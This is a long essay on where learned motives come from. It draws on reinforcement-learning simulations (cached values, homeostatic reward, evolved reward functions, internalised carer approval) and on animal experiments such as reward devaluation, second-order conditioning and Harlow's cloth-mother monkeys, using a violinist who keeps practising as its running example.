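The values in the table are forecasts of hugs. The click is still worth nothing in itself, as becomes clear when the hugs stop. Suppose the violinist's father dies after the values have settled. The first time she plays without a hug, the last note drops from 10 to 5, but the tuning note stays at 9 and the click at 8.1. The second time, the tuning note falls to 6.75. The click doesn't change until the third time, when it falls to just under 7.1. If she keeps playing, every value sinks towards 0. For a few days she would open the case as eagerly as ever, although the hugs, the only thing that had made it worth opening, were gone. Her desire would look independent of the hugs because her forecasts were out of date. Out-of-date forecasts can't explain why the adult violinist still plays, because she has gone on for years.

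Rigoli argues that a learner can also come to value a cue as an end in itself. Repeated pairing with a reward leaves the cue with a "cached" value, a stored number with no record of where it came from, and this number can enter the reward function itself when the learner later makes plans. His main evidence is that rats will work for a cue even after experimenters have made the food it used to signal worthless. He considers the objection that a reward function cannot, by definition, contain cached values, and replies that anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned must allow something similar.

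That reply is reasonable, but copying values can count the same reward twice. Suppose the violinist copies the click's 8.1 into her reward function while her father is still alive. Opening the case is now worth 8.1 in itself and another 8.1 as a forecast of the hug, or 16.2 in total. If she copies each new total, the value will keep growing, which is perhaps what is wrong with the miser. A copied value that never changed would also last forever, whereas Rigoli notes that learned rewards gradually stop motivating choices when no inborn reward accompanies them. A working model therefore needs rules for when to copy a value, how much of it to copy, and how the copy fades. Most existing formulas don't even separate the value a cue has in itself from its value as a sign of food.

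Rigoli suggests that evolution produced animals that mistake means for ends because doing so saves thought. Nobody can work out every line of play in a game of chess, and hunting was probably no simpler. If money leads to good things in most situations, a person who seeks it for its own sake will do nearly as well as one who recalculates its uses every time, and with far less effort. Computer scientists write algorithms that split a complex task into subgoals for a similar reason, though in those algorithms a subgoal remains a means to completing the task.

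### Where the first reward comes from

So far, the hug's value of 10 has been an assumption. The psychologist Clark Hull tried to explain what makes something a reward in the first place. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a set of principles dated November 1949, he proposed that a response to a stimulus grows stronger when a need diminishes soon after the response. On this account, food is a reward because it reduces hunger. Hull added that any neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement will become a reinforcer too, even if that reinforcement was itself learned. In principle, a chain of such learning could lead from hunger to wanting almost anything.

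Hull also wrote a formula for how strongly an animal will tend to act:

tendency to respond = drive × stimulus intensity × incentive × delay factor × habit strength

UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a university page about one of Hull's students, reduces Hull's model to drive times habit. Because the terms multiply, a rat that knows a maze perfectly won't run it if it has no drive, and neither will a starving rat that has learned nothing. Hull also quantified drive, with hunger peaking after about 59 hours without food and then falling as the animal weakened.

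Hull's theory lost favour, partly because animals will work for things that meet no need, such as saccharin. Hull also presented learned reinforcement as a corollary of his principle about needs, but it is hard to see how it follows, since a light that signals food doesn't reduce hunger.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, filled the gap by joining Hull's idea to the modern learning rules. They start from set points, the levels of blood sugar, temperature, water and so on that a body needs to maintain. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points. Reward is the fall in that distance:

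reward = drive before − drive after

The learner then passes this reward back along a chain of cues in the usual way, and the light gains value because it predicts a fall in drive.

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100, its drive is the square of the distance from that point, and a meal is worth the amount by which it reduces drive. Each meal adds 20 to the animal's energy. An animal at 60 has a drive of 40² = 1,600. A meal takes it to 80, where its drive is 20² = 400, so the meal is worth 1,200. For an animal that starts at 80, the same meal takes drive from 400 to 0 and is worth 400. If that animal eats again, it reaches 120, its drive returns to 400, and the meal is worth −400. The first meal is worth more to the hungrier animal because the distance is squared. If drive were simply the distance, the first two meals would each be worth 20.

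It also makes the animal cautious. At 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 is worth 1,200, while an even chance of 40 or nothing is worth 800 on average. When several needs are involved, Keramati and Gutkin combine them so that a severe need reduces the appeal of anything that doesn't address it. In one version of their formula (the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deficits), the meal worth 1,200 to an animal that is only hungry is worth about 613 to one equally short of food and water.

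Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward will keep its body as close to the set points as it can, provided it discounts the future. Call the successive drives D0, D1, D2 and so on. The discounted rewards are (D0 − D1) + γ(D1 − D2) + γ²(D2 − D3), and so on until the animal reaches its set point. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D0 − (1 − γ) × (D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + …)

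D0 is fixed, so the total can increase only if the later drives get smaller. For example, an animal at 60 might be able to reach 100 in two steps, either through 80 or by first starving down to 40. With a discount of 0.9, going through 80 earns 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560, while starving first earns −2,000 + 0.9 × 3,600 = 1,240. Without discounting, both routes earn 1,600, so the animal would have no reason to avoid starving first.

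The claim that animals pursue reward is empty if "reward" just means whatever they pursue. The same worry applied to reinforcement hedonism. Keramati and Gutkin's theory avoids this problem because an experimenter can measure blood sugar without watching what the animal chooses. The theory also suggests how a creature could protect its life without wanting to survive, even if a Stoic might have seen its behaviour as attachment to its own preservation. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 learners that began 30 units from the set point, had no information about danger and could move in either direction. Each step outwards was a small punishment, so the learners turned back, and in 1,500 trials none got further than 61 units away.

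The theory is less tidy for food that animals eat for its taste. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its need, and that saccharin misleads this estimate. For very tasty foods, they add a bonus to the reward. In their example, a bonus of 400 per meal has exactly the same effect as raising the set point from 100 to 110, so the animal overeats. They had evidence from the brain for adding the bonus, but a term that represents tastiness apart from need is in effect another primitive.

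They also say that the theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system in the body. They call extending it to company or novelty "a key challenge for the future". Later work such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has applied the approach to eating over longer periods, but it still doesn't cover the violinist's hug.

### Set points for careers

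Juechems and Summerfield (2019) propose in *Where does value come from?* that people form new set points as they learn. A person might have set points for money, moral worth and professional status, alongside the inborn ones for food and water. Reward is again the reduction in distance from her set points.

Their example is a school student choosing a career. She decides to become a lawyer and works backwards, because she cannot compare every possible future and pick the most rewarding. To get into law school she needs good exam results, so she stays in tonight to study. Suppose her career is 40 points short of its set point, her friendships are 10 points short, and an evening can close 5 points of either gap. If the reward is the reduction in squared distance, studying is worth 1,600 − 1,225 = 375 and seeing friends is worth 100 − 25 = 75, so she studies. If she neglects her friends until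 that gap reaches 50 points, an evening with them is worth 475 and she goes out.

This deals with the problem of delay. She gets some reward tonight because she is closer to being a lawyer, so it doesn't matter much that the job is ten years off. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) had made a similar proposal in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*. They think a person weighs costs and benefits carefully when choosing a goal, but that once she has committed to it, progress becomes rewarding almost regardless of what the goal is worth, which is why people find it hard to stop playing solitaire. They doubt that an active goal can usually be more than a few days away, so a distant ambition has to become a series of nearer goals.

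The evidence for set points outside the body is weaker. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who tend to go home once they have earned a fixed sum, even on busy days when an extra hour would earn the most. They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the size of the smaller herd, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. Whether people added to the smaller herd depended about equally on which animals were on offer and how uneven the herds had become. But the payment rule rewarded keeping the herds even, so the experiment shows that people can balance two goals when they are paid to do so. It doesn't show that they treat work and friendship this way.

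It is harder to explain where the set points come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, the student can't have chosen the goal because of its reward. Juechems and Summerfield recognise this circularity and admit that they don't know the answer, but they suggest several possibilities. Simple needs might give rise to simple goals, which in turn require more complex ones. Friends and advertisers might suggest goals. The choice might also be partly arbitrary.

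If goals grow out of needs, the student's ambition derives from them, and motives can still be reduced to a few drives. If people can adopt almost any goal and then find progress towards it rewarding, the only basic motive behind her ambition is a general tendency to close the gap between how things are and how she wants them to be. That tendency would fit any ambition, so it cannot explain why she has this one.

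### What evolution would make rewarding

Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulated animals to test whether the ideal animal would find only survival and reproduction rewarding and treat everything else as a means to them. They separated fitness (how well an animal's life goes by evolution's standard) from the reward function that guides its learning. Then they searched for the reward functions that led to the most fitness.

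In one simulation, an animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step when it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The corners differed from one animal to the next, so each had to learn where its food and water were during its lifetime of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Animals that were rewarded only for not being hungry did very badly. Many reward functions beat the best one that ignored thirst, and all of them penalised thirst. The best function overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered too, because if not being thirsty was too rewarding, the animals drank when they should have been eating.

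An animal with no inborn dislike of thirst could still have learned to value water, just as the violinist learned to value the click, because value would have moved back from food to water over many trips. But that takes time, and the animals that already disliked thirst had an advantage from the start. Singh and colleagues sensibly suggest that the inborn reward function should contain what is true in every environment, such as the need to drink before eating, while learning handles what varies, such as the location of the water.

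Their other simulation produced something like curiosity. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped soon after an animal opened one, so the animal had to eat at once. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing an animal did in that time could increase its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made opening boxes mildly rewarding. Animals with this reward function played with boxes during that time and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared, while those rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

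These results count against theories that treat survival as the only basic drive. If brains came about in a similar way, a newborn would have several inborn rewards, some only loosely connected to staying alive, and would not have to care about survival itself. The results don't show how many rewards there would be, because the researchers decided in advance which features of the world a reward function could respond to, and tried every option on their list with only one fairly simple kind of learner. A cleverer learner might have worked out the importance of water quickly enough not to need the inborn dislike of thirst.

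More recent simulations give the designer less control. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated animals inherit a reward function from a parent, with mutations, and die of hunger or old age, without a central procedure selecting among them. Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025) models rewards that keep changing as the environment changes. If real rewards change like this, a list of primary human rewards that is correct for one period of our history could be wrong for another.

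### When the carer leaves

None of these models explains why the violinist kept playing after her father died. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates almost exactly that situation.

In one simulation, a learner moved around a grid of 25 squares containing three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and the only reward was the 0.4 that a carer gave it whenever it reached the green square. The layout changed every time, so it had to learn to find the square rather than memorise a route. After 6,000 rounds the carer left. An ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square, as one would expect when every step is penalised and nothing is rewarded.

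The researchers gave another learner a network that learned to predict what the carer would reward. While the carer was present, this network trained on the rewards the learner received. After the carer left, the network's predictions replaced the missing rewards. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose carer had stayed.

The extra network estimates only whether the carer would have approved of the current action in the current situation, and the learner treats that estimate as a reward. A value function, by contrast, predicts all future reward, so its estimates fall when the rewards stop. Because the network does not predict that the carer will return, the learner's pursuit of the green square is derived but no longer instrumental, so far as those terms apply to a program.

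It is not very surprising that it kept going, because the researchers designed the network to take over when the carer left and gave the network no new information that might change it. The tests in new situations are more informative. The researchers trained learners with one obstacle, removed the carer and then gave the learners five obstacles. Learners that could keep training on the internal rewards did better than learners whose habits were frozen when the carer left, and the difference between them and learners still rewarded by a carer was not statistically significant. Similarly, a habit the violinist formed on nursery tunes wouldn't teach her Bach, but an inner sense of what her father would have liked might help her learn it.

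Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained learners to help. Another character wanted to reach the green square but a boulder blocked its way, and the carer rewarded the learner when that character got there. After the carer left, learners with the extra network kept moving boulders for others in new layouts, while learners without it stopped. This gives some support to both reinforcement hedonists and believers in altruism, because the concern for someone else's success came from reward but no longer depended on the carer's reward.

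Internalisation can also go wrong. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal rewards rose after the carer left, even as it reached the green square less and less often. It had found loops that earned these faulty internal rewards. The researchers also suggest that if the carer had rewarded the learner for moving the boulder, a natural thing to praise, it would probably have learned to treat moving boulders as the goal. A child has to work out whether her parents are praising an end or a means, and this learner had no way to do so.

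### Telling the routes apart

There are now several possible explanations for why a woman keeps practising long after anyone has praised her for it. She may have copied the learned value of playing into her reward function, acquired a set point for how well she plays, or formed an internal version of her father's approval.

Rigoli adds a possibility that would be harder to reconcile with reducing motives to a few basic drives. Perhaps she watched her father love music and took over his goal, without any reward to her or to him. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. In a 1961 study, Albert Bandura and colleagues found that children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it later, although nobody had rewarded the adult. But the children may only have copied the movements, so Rigoli describes a better test. The learner watches someone press a lever to get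 a light, and is later given a chain that turns on the same light. Pulling the chain would suggest that the learner wants the light. If people acquire goals this way, some of their desires don't grow from earlier rewards, unless the tendency to adopt other people's goals counts as a basic drive.

Abstract goals are another open problem. The formulas deal with stimuli such as clicks and lights, but a goal like generosity can't be seen or heard directly. Rigoli suggests that a person who has learned to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to her parents might infer that she values respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He calls this speculative.

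The simulations answer the objection that it seems absurd for a love of Bach to come from hugs when the two have nothing in common. A program that starts with a single reward can end up pursuing something quite unlike it, and can continue after the reward has gone. This doesn't show that any violinist developed this way, because programmers chose the reward, the learning rule and the simulated world, and an inborn taste for music would have produced the same daily practice.

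The routes make different predictions. With a set point, the violinist should ease off when she reaches her standard and work harder after a bad concert. With a copied value, she should slowly lose interest if nothing else good comes of playing. With an internalised father, she should keep his mistakes. If he praised her only for playing fast, she should still rush the slow movements. We need an experiment such as devaluation to find out which route applies to a real animal or person.

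## Animal experiments on learned and inborn wants

Psychologists have tested whether a learned want can last after its original cause is gone. They train a rat to press a lever for a reward, make the rat stop wanting the reward, and see whether it keeps pressing. Others have looked for inborn wants beyond the usual short list of food, sex and avoiding pain by offering animals things that meet no bodily need.

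### Spoiling the reward

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind for free. They then made the rats ill with injections of lithium chloride, some after eating the earned food and the others after eating the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn from pressing it that the food now disgusted them. The rats that had fallen ill after eating the earned food pressed less than the others, so their pressing must have depended partly on wanting that food.

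After long training, however, rats often keep pressing a lever for a food they no longer value, which is usually explained as habit. Allport pointed out that rats that learn a task when hungry will often perform it when full, and this was part of his evidence that motives become independent of their origins. But these rats may be acting out of habit rather than from a new motive.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, got around this problem. As Rigoli describes their experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. An old habit can't explain this, because pressing a lever for the cue was new. A desire for sugar water can't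 easily explain it either, because the pairing with lithium chloride had made the sugar water lose its value.

In 2007 Burke, Franz and colleagues ran a similar test, reported in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Eleven hungry rats learned that a cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. Some of them then repeatedly ate the pellets in their home cages and got an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards, until they refused to eat any more. The others got the same pellets and injections, but on different days. The experimenters then took the food cup out of the training box and gave the rats a choice of two new actions, such as pressing a lever or pulling a chain. About every other time, one action turned on the food cue for a second. The other action turned on a cue that had not become a signal for food.

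That control cue matters because rats will sometimes press a lever just to turn on a light. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue, and making their pellets disgusting had no significant effect.

But with only 11 rats in two groups, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. Even the overall preference for the food cue was only just significant (p = 0.043), although 12 more rats, the healthy controls in another part of the study, showed the same pattern, which is reassuring. It is also unclear whether rats that fell ill in their home cages remembered this in the training box. If they didn't, they may have worked for the cue because they still expected something nice.

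Another experiment from the laboratory helps with this worry. Burke and colleagues made a cue that could work only by bringing a particular food to mind. Suppose a rat has learned that a light comes before grape pellets. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and switches to banana pellets, which rats like just as much. The light already predicts something equally good, so the sound adds only information about the flavour. Five rats worked for a cue like this about as much as for an ordinary food cue. But in the laboratory's related work, healthy rats stopped working for such a cue altogether once its food was worthless. Rats can evidently use what they have learned about a spoiled food when choosing what to do in the box.

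A rat may therefore work for a cue because the cue has become good in itself or because it reminds the rat of a food, and counting lever presses alone would not reveal which. An ordinary food cue probably works in both ways at once. The two ways seem to involve different parts of the brain. Rigoli cites a 2008 experiment by Burke and others, in which damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, affected rats' work for a cue as a means to food but not as an end. Damage centred on the basolateral amygdala, deeper in the brain, had a larger effect. In the 2007 study, the 12 rats with this damage showed no preference for the food cue.

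Similarly, the violinist may play for both music and praise, in which case losing the praise would weaken her desire to play without ending it.

### Longer chains

In these experiments the cue came right before the food. A love of Bach is much further from any primary reward, so it matters whether value can pass from one learned cue to another and, if so, whether that value still depends on the original reward.

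*Pavlovian Second-Order Conditioning* (Rescorla, 1980) describes a 1972 demonstration with rats pressing a lever for food. Eight times, the rats saw a ten-second light followed by a half-second shock. Then, six times, they heard a tone followed by the light, with no more shocks. By the end, the tone almost completely stopped their lever pressing, although no shock had ever followed it. Rats that received the tone and light separately, or the light and shock separately, showed less fear of the tone.

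We can call the light the near cue, because it came right before the shock, and the tone the far cue. The method also works with food. Rats become restless when they expect a meal, and a far cue that predicts a near cue for food makes them restless too.

Rigoli recounts that when experimenters made the food worthless after this kind of training, the near cue lost its effect on the rats, as expected, but the far cue kept its effect. It was as if the violinist, once the hugs meant nothing to her, stopped caring about the last note of her piece but still felt a thrill when she opened the case.

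The result is odd enough to need more than one kind of evidence. Bombace (1982), in *Interactions between Pavlovian first- and second-order conditioning*, describes several experiments Rescorla ran on rats that had already learned to fear both cues. In one, he played the unpleasant noise that had first caused the fear until the rats got used to it. They became less afraid of the near cue but not of the far one. In another, he made the original punishment stronger, and only the near cue became more frightening. He also presented the near cue on its own until the rats' fear of it declined, but they still feared the far cue as much as before.

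Rescorla suggested that a rat in these experiments may remember that it was afraid after the far cue "without remembering the sources of that fear". On this account, the rat links the cue to an emotional response, with no record of the shock. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, describe further evidence for this view from rats' movements. When a cue predicts food, rats typically jerk their heads if it is a sound and rear up if it is a light. When the far cue was a sound and the near cue was a light, the rats mostly jerked their heads at the sound. Peter Holland, who ran these experiments, concluded that the rats had linked the sound to the motivational state that food produces, because they had not just copied their response to the light.

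This is a good candidate for the process Mill needed. If a miser's love of money worked like a far cue, he would still want money after learning that it could no longer buy anything, because its buying power would play no part in attracting him.

But far cues sometimes do depend on near ones. Bombace reports that in pigeons that had learned to peck lighted keys, weakening the near cue also weakened the far one. Rescorla taught pigeons two far cues, each paired with its own near cue, and then weakened one near cue. The pigeons lost interest only in the far cue that had been paired with it. Gostolupce and colleagues report that the far cue also tends to depend on the near one when the two appear at the same time rather than in sequence, or when they are of the same kind, such as two lights. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* covers some experiments that found this dependence in people and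 others that did not, but some of them lacked the control group needed to make them informative.

The evidence from rats also has a gap, which Rigoli mentions only in passing. Experimenters have measured how rats react to a far cue after the food becomes worthless, but nobody has tested whether rats will then work to get one. Rigoli nevertheless infers that rats value the far cue entirely for itself. This is risky because rats don't always react to the cues they will work for. Rats stopped reacting to a near cue when its food became worthless, yet the rats in Parkinson's study still worked for one. Rats might also react to a far cue that they wouldn't work for.

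Chains have practical limits too. Bombace noted in 1982 that researchers had not looked beyond the far cue to a third or fourth link. Fear can pass to a far cue after as few as four pairings with the near cue, but if the pairings continue without a shock, the rat may learn that the far cue means no shock is coming. In one experiment, a hundred pairings had this effect. The young violinist's routine avoided this problem because it ended in a hug every time. But a long chain of wants that never led back to a primary reward would be hard to build by association alone.

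### Wants that grow from pain

Mill thought that people come to love virtue largely because it protects them from pain. They could learn to love it this way only if the absence of pain were enough to make something attractive.

There is some evidence that a cue can become a learned punishment, since rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a cue for electric shock. In other experiments, rats preferred options that turned on a safety signal, a cue that an expected shock would not come. Rigoli points out, however, that nobody has yet shown that rats want the safety signal for itself. They may want it only because it means no shock. Experimenters could test this by making the shock harmless and seeing whether rats still worked for the signal.

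This gap is surprisingly large, given how many philosophers have treated freedom from pain as the root of human motives. Experiments with sugar provide the best evidence that a learned want can become an end in itself.

### How much of Allport's claim survives

Allport said that the tie between an adult motive and its origin is historical and no longer functional. The rats' behavior supports this in one respect, because they worked for a cue even when they no longer valued the food that had made it valuable. The cue's value therefore no longer depended entirely on the food's present value.

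This support is limited. Burke's rats had at most three half-hour sessions in which to lose interest, while Allport was talking about motives that last for decades. Learned rewards usually fade if no primary reward ever follows them, so a motive that survives the loss of its original reward for a few days might just be fading slowly.

Fading is sometimes temporary. When a rat has stopped responding to a cue in one box, it often responds again if the experimenter presents the cue in a different box, or sometimes if enough time has passed. The rat seems to have learned only that the cue leads to nothing in that box or at that time. If learned wants behave the same way, a violinist who had lost all interest in playing at home might regain it in a new city. But this evidence is about automatic reactions such as salivating, and Rigoli says it is still an open question whether learned rewards return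 like this.

He also argues that human values are more durable, since people acquire most of their ethical values when young and largely keep them. This supports Allport less than it seems to, because a person who learned honesty at home usually goes on to live among people who praise honesty and punish lying, so her honesty rarely goes unrewarded for long. To test Allport's claim, we would need people whose values had brought them no reward for years.

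The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained the strength of some learned wants differently. He thought that money and praise are especially powerful because they come with many different rewards, such as food and drink. A want with many sources should also persist, since a person is rarely well fed, rested and popular all at once. Experiments have given this idea only modest support.

Experiments on rats provide fairly good evidence for Allport's claim that a motive can stop depending on the current value of its original reward, but none for his claim that it can then persist indefinitely without any reward.

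### Cloth mothers

In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a baby loves its mother because she feeds it. On this theory, the mother is a learned reward, like the light before the sugar water.

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, tested the theory on newborn rhesus monkeys and reported the results in *The Nature of Love* (1958). He took eight monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial mothers. One was a frame of bare wire mesh, and the other was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Both were warm. Four monkeys got their milk from a bottle in the cloth mother, and the other four got it from the wire mother.

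The monkeys became attached to the cloth mother even when the wire mother fed them. Within a few weeks both groups were spending roughly fifteen hours a day or more on the cloth mother and only an hour or two on the wire one. The monkeys that fed from the wire mother also spent less time on her as they got older. If babies learned to love whatever fed them, that time should have increased. When Harlow frightened the monkeys with a toy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth mother and clung to her.

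It's hard to see how the feeding theory could explain these monkeys, since they had ample chance to learn an attachment to wire. The simplest explanation is that soft contact is rewarding in itself. If so, the violinist's hugs need not have got their value from milk.

However, the experiment doesn't show that monkeys have an inborn drive for love, because clinging to towelling is much simpler than loving someone. Monkeys that grew up with only a cloth mother later had great trouble mating and caring for their young, so they had evidently missed something that a real mother provides. Their difficulties don't show whether they lacked another primary reward or just practice with other monkeys.

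### Puzzles, windows and saccharin

In 1950 Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of pins, hooks and hasps. Although solving it opened nothing and earned no food, the monkeys learned to take it apart over 12 days. When the experimenters later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys tended to do worse.

Robert Butler, a student of Harlow's, shut monkeys in a covered box with two small doors marked with different colours. Only pushing the door with the right colour gave the monkey a view of the laboratory outside, which lasted half a minute. In 1953 he reported that monkeys learned which colour to choose and went on choosing it for the view. In later experiments they worked harder to see another monkey than to see an empty room.

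Saccharin posed a similar problem. It is sweet but has no calories, so it leaves a hungry animal as hungry as before. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn which way to turn in a maze in order to drink it. Sheffield and two other colleagues then found that male rats learned to run to a female even though the experimenters always separated the pair before ejaculation, which must have left the males more aroused than when they started.

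### The end of Hull's theory

Hull had proposed that a response becomes stronger when it reduces a need. Solving a puzzle does not reduce any of a monkey's needs, and Sheffield's male rats learned to do something that increased their drive. These results contradicted Hull's definition of a reward, not just a detail of his formulas.

His defenders could try to explain the results as learned rewards, but they would have to assume that learned rewards last far longer than they do in other experiments. Rats may have learned to like sweetness because it always came with nourishment in their mother's milk, and monkeys may have learned to like handling objects because they sometimes find food that way. But learned rewards fade when nothing follows them. Saccharin has no nourishment, so rats that drink it every day should soon lose interest, yet Sheffield and Roby found that they didn't.

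A better reply was that Hull was right about needs but had missed some. Perhaps monkeys need something to look at as they need water. Psychologists of the time had a reasonable test for a drive, so this reply wasn't necessarily ad hoc. An animal should work harder for something after going without it, and stop after getting plenty. Curiosity partly passes this test, since Butler found that monkeys opened the window more often after some hours without a view.

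If an interest in views or puzzles counts as a need, the word no longer means what Hull meant by it. An animal without water will die, and a physiologist can measure how much water it lacks. The physiologist could measure a shortage of views only by the monkey's interest in them. Harlow and his colleagues used a "manipulation drive" to explain why monkeys play with puzzles, but the explanation is circular, because the evidence for the drive is that the monkeys play with the puzzles. A theorist could explain any behavior this way, even two opposite behaviors, by naming a drive for each.

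Hull's idea was partly right. In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen pumped milk straight into rats' stomachs, bypassing taste. The rats still learned to turn towards the side of a maze where this happened, though they learned faster when they could drink the milk. Meeting a need is therefore rewarding in itself, but so is the taste of saccharin, which meets no need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste serves as an estimate of nourishment, which would connect the two findings but would not explain why looking through a window is rewarding.

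No single principle has turned out to generate the whole list of primary rewards, but the list is still fairly short. Rigoli thinks there is good evidence that people have at least two kinds of inborn motive beyond the bodily ones, social and cognitive. He points out that very young children in every culture researchers have studied seek closeness and help other people, and that they are often curious when there is nothing else to gain. Children old enough to be tested for helpfulness have already had a good deal of time to learn, so Harlow's newborn monkeys are in some ways better evidence. Adding contact and curiosity to food, water, sex and pain is not the unchecked growth in the number of instincts that Allport complained about, provided that each addition helps predict more than the behaviour that suggested it.

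A longer list of primary drives also makes Allport's lasting motives easier to explain. Suppose a musician keeps playing for decades after the original praise has stopped. Learning a difficult piece of Bach is a lot like working out how to undo a set of hooks and hasps. If people find such problems rewarding in themselves, as monkeys seem to, then playing has given her a primary reward ever since she took up the violin, and her motive need not have become self-sustaining. Her father's hugs may have done little more than get her started.

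## Whether feeling good is what makes a thing wanted

A musician who finds difficult pieces rewarding usually enjoys them too, and may play them for the enjoyment. The animal experiments discussed so far don't show that enjoyment motivates behavior, because a rat that works for a light might feel nothing when the light comes on. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have argued that animals learn what to want from how things make them feel. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that an animal can come to want something more without liking it more. These claims look hard to reconcile, and both bear on whether human motives can be traced back to pleasure and pain.

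### Learning what food is worth

In 1992 Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then fed some of them until they were no longer hungry and gave all the rats the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. According to Rigoli's summary, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing did bring food, the full rats stopped after a few tries. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues repeated the finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Losing their hunger made no detectable difference to how much rats pressed, unless they had already eaten the food pellets when they weren't hungry.

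*Animal emotion*, a review of how researchers define emotion in animals, describes how Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for protein pellets or a starchy solution and then let some of them go hungry. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had earlier tried the food while hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning, in which an animal finds out what a food or drink is worth to it in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

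This is odd if hunger is an inborn desire for food. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that young rats that went without food for the first time ate much less than they needed, though they soon learned to eat more. Hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before, and thirsty pups behaved the same way with water. So the basic drive may be narrower than the word "hunger" suggests. A rat may be born with a tendency to find food good when it tastes it, and have to learn from this that food is worth looking for.

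### Pleasure as a teacher

Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, trace Dickinson's explanation of incentive learning to a holiday he took in Sicily. He ate his first watermelon in a market square in Palermo when he was thirsty, and thought it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he went back for more melon. The sight of it made him briefly queasy, and it now tasted disgusting. Sickness puts people off new flavours more than familiar ones, so he had come to loathe the melon and not the wine. But he had still wanted melon when he set out for the square, because he hadn't yet discovered that he loathed it.

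Dickinson and Balleine ran a similar experiment. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water for one session, then immediately gave them an injection that made them mildly ill. When the rats got the lever back, with no sugar water, they pressed it as readily as if they had never been ill. Other rats tasted sugar water in a different cage between the illness and the test, and they showed little interest in the lever. The rats in Burke's experiments had plenty of chances to learn how the pellets now tasted to them, because they kept eating them between injections.

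According to the hedonic interface theory, which Dickinson and Balleine built on these results, two systems control behaviour. A reflex system responds directly to hunger, thirst and poisoning. It makes an animal swallow or spit, and forms habits. A planning system stores beliefs about what leads to what and a value for each goal, but it has no direct information about the state of the body. Feelings connect the two systems. When Dickinson tasted the melon, he was aware of the melon and of his disgust at the same time, so his planning system lowered the value of melon.

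If this is right, changing how a food feels when an animal tastes it should change how much the animal later works for it. Balleine and colleagues gave poisoned rats an anti-nausea drug before the rats tasted the sugar water again. These rats later pressed the lever more readily than rats that had tasted the sugar water without the drug. In another experiment, rats ate a tasty food after an injection of midazolam, a sedative that makes rats respond to food with more signs of pleasure. They later pressed a lever for that food more than rats that had never eaten it under the drug.

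Another claim of the theory is that a goal's value, once set, no longer depends on feeling. Giving rats the anti-nausea drug during the lever test, rather than when they tasted the sugar water, made no difference. Dickinson still avoids watermelon without needing to feel sick, and he doesn't know whether it would still disgust him. Similarly, a violinist could decide to practise tomorrow without feeling any pleasure at the thought, because she has enjoyed practising in the past. On this theory, she has learned what to pursue through pleasure but need not be pursuing pleasure itself. As Garson noticed, this is close to reinforcement hedonism, though the theory also allows for values that come from other sources.

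### Wanting more without liking more

Berridge measures a rat's pleasure by watching its face. An experimenter squirts a liquid into the rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get it. A sweet liquid makes the rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, while a bitter one makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies make similar faces. Berridge calls the pleased reactions "liking", in quotation marks, because he doesn't assume that the rat consciously feels anything.

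He uses "wanting", also in quotation marks, for the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal. The smell of a bakery can exert this pull on someone who has decided not to eat. This pull differs from the ordinary desire to buy bread for tomorrow, which involves a plan and beliefs about shops.

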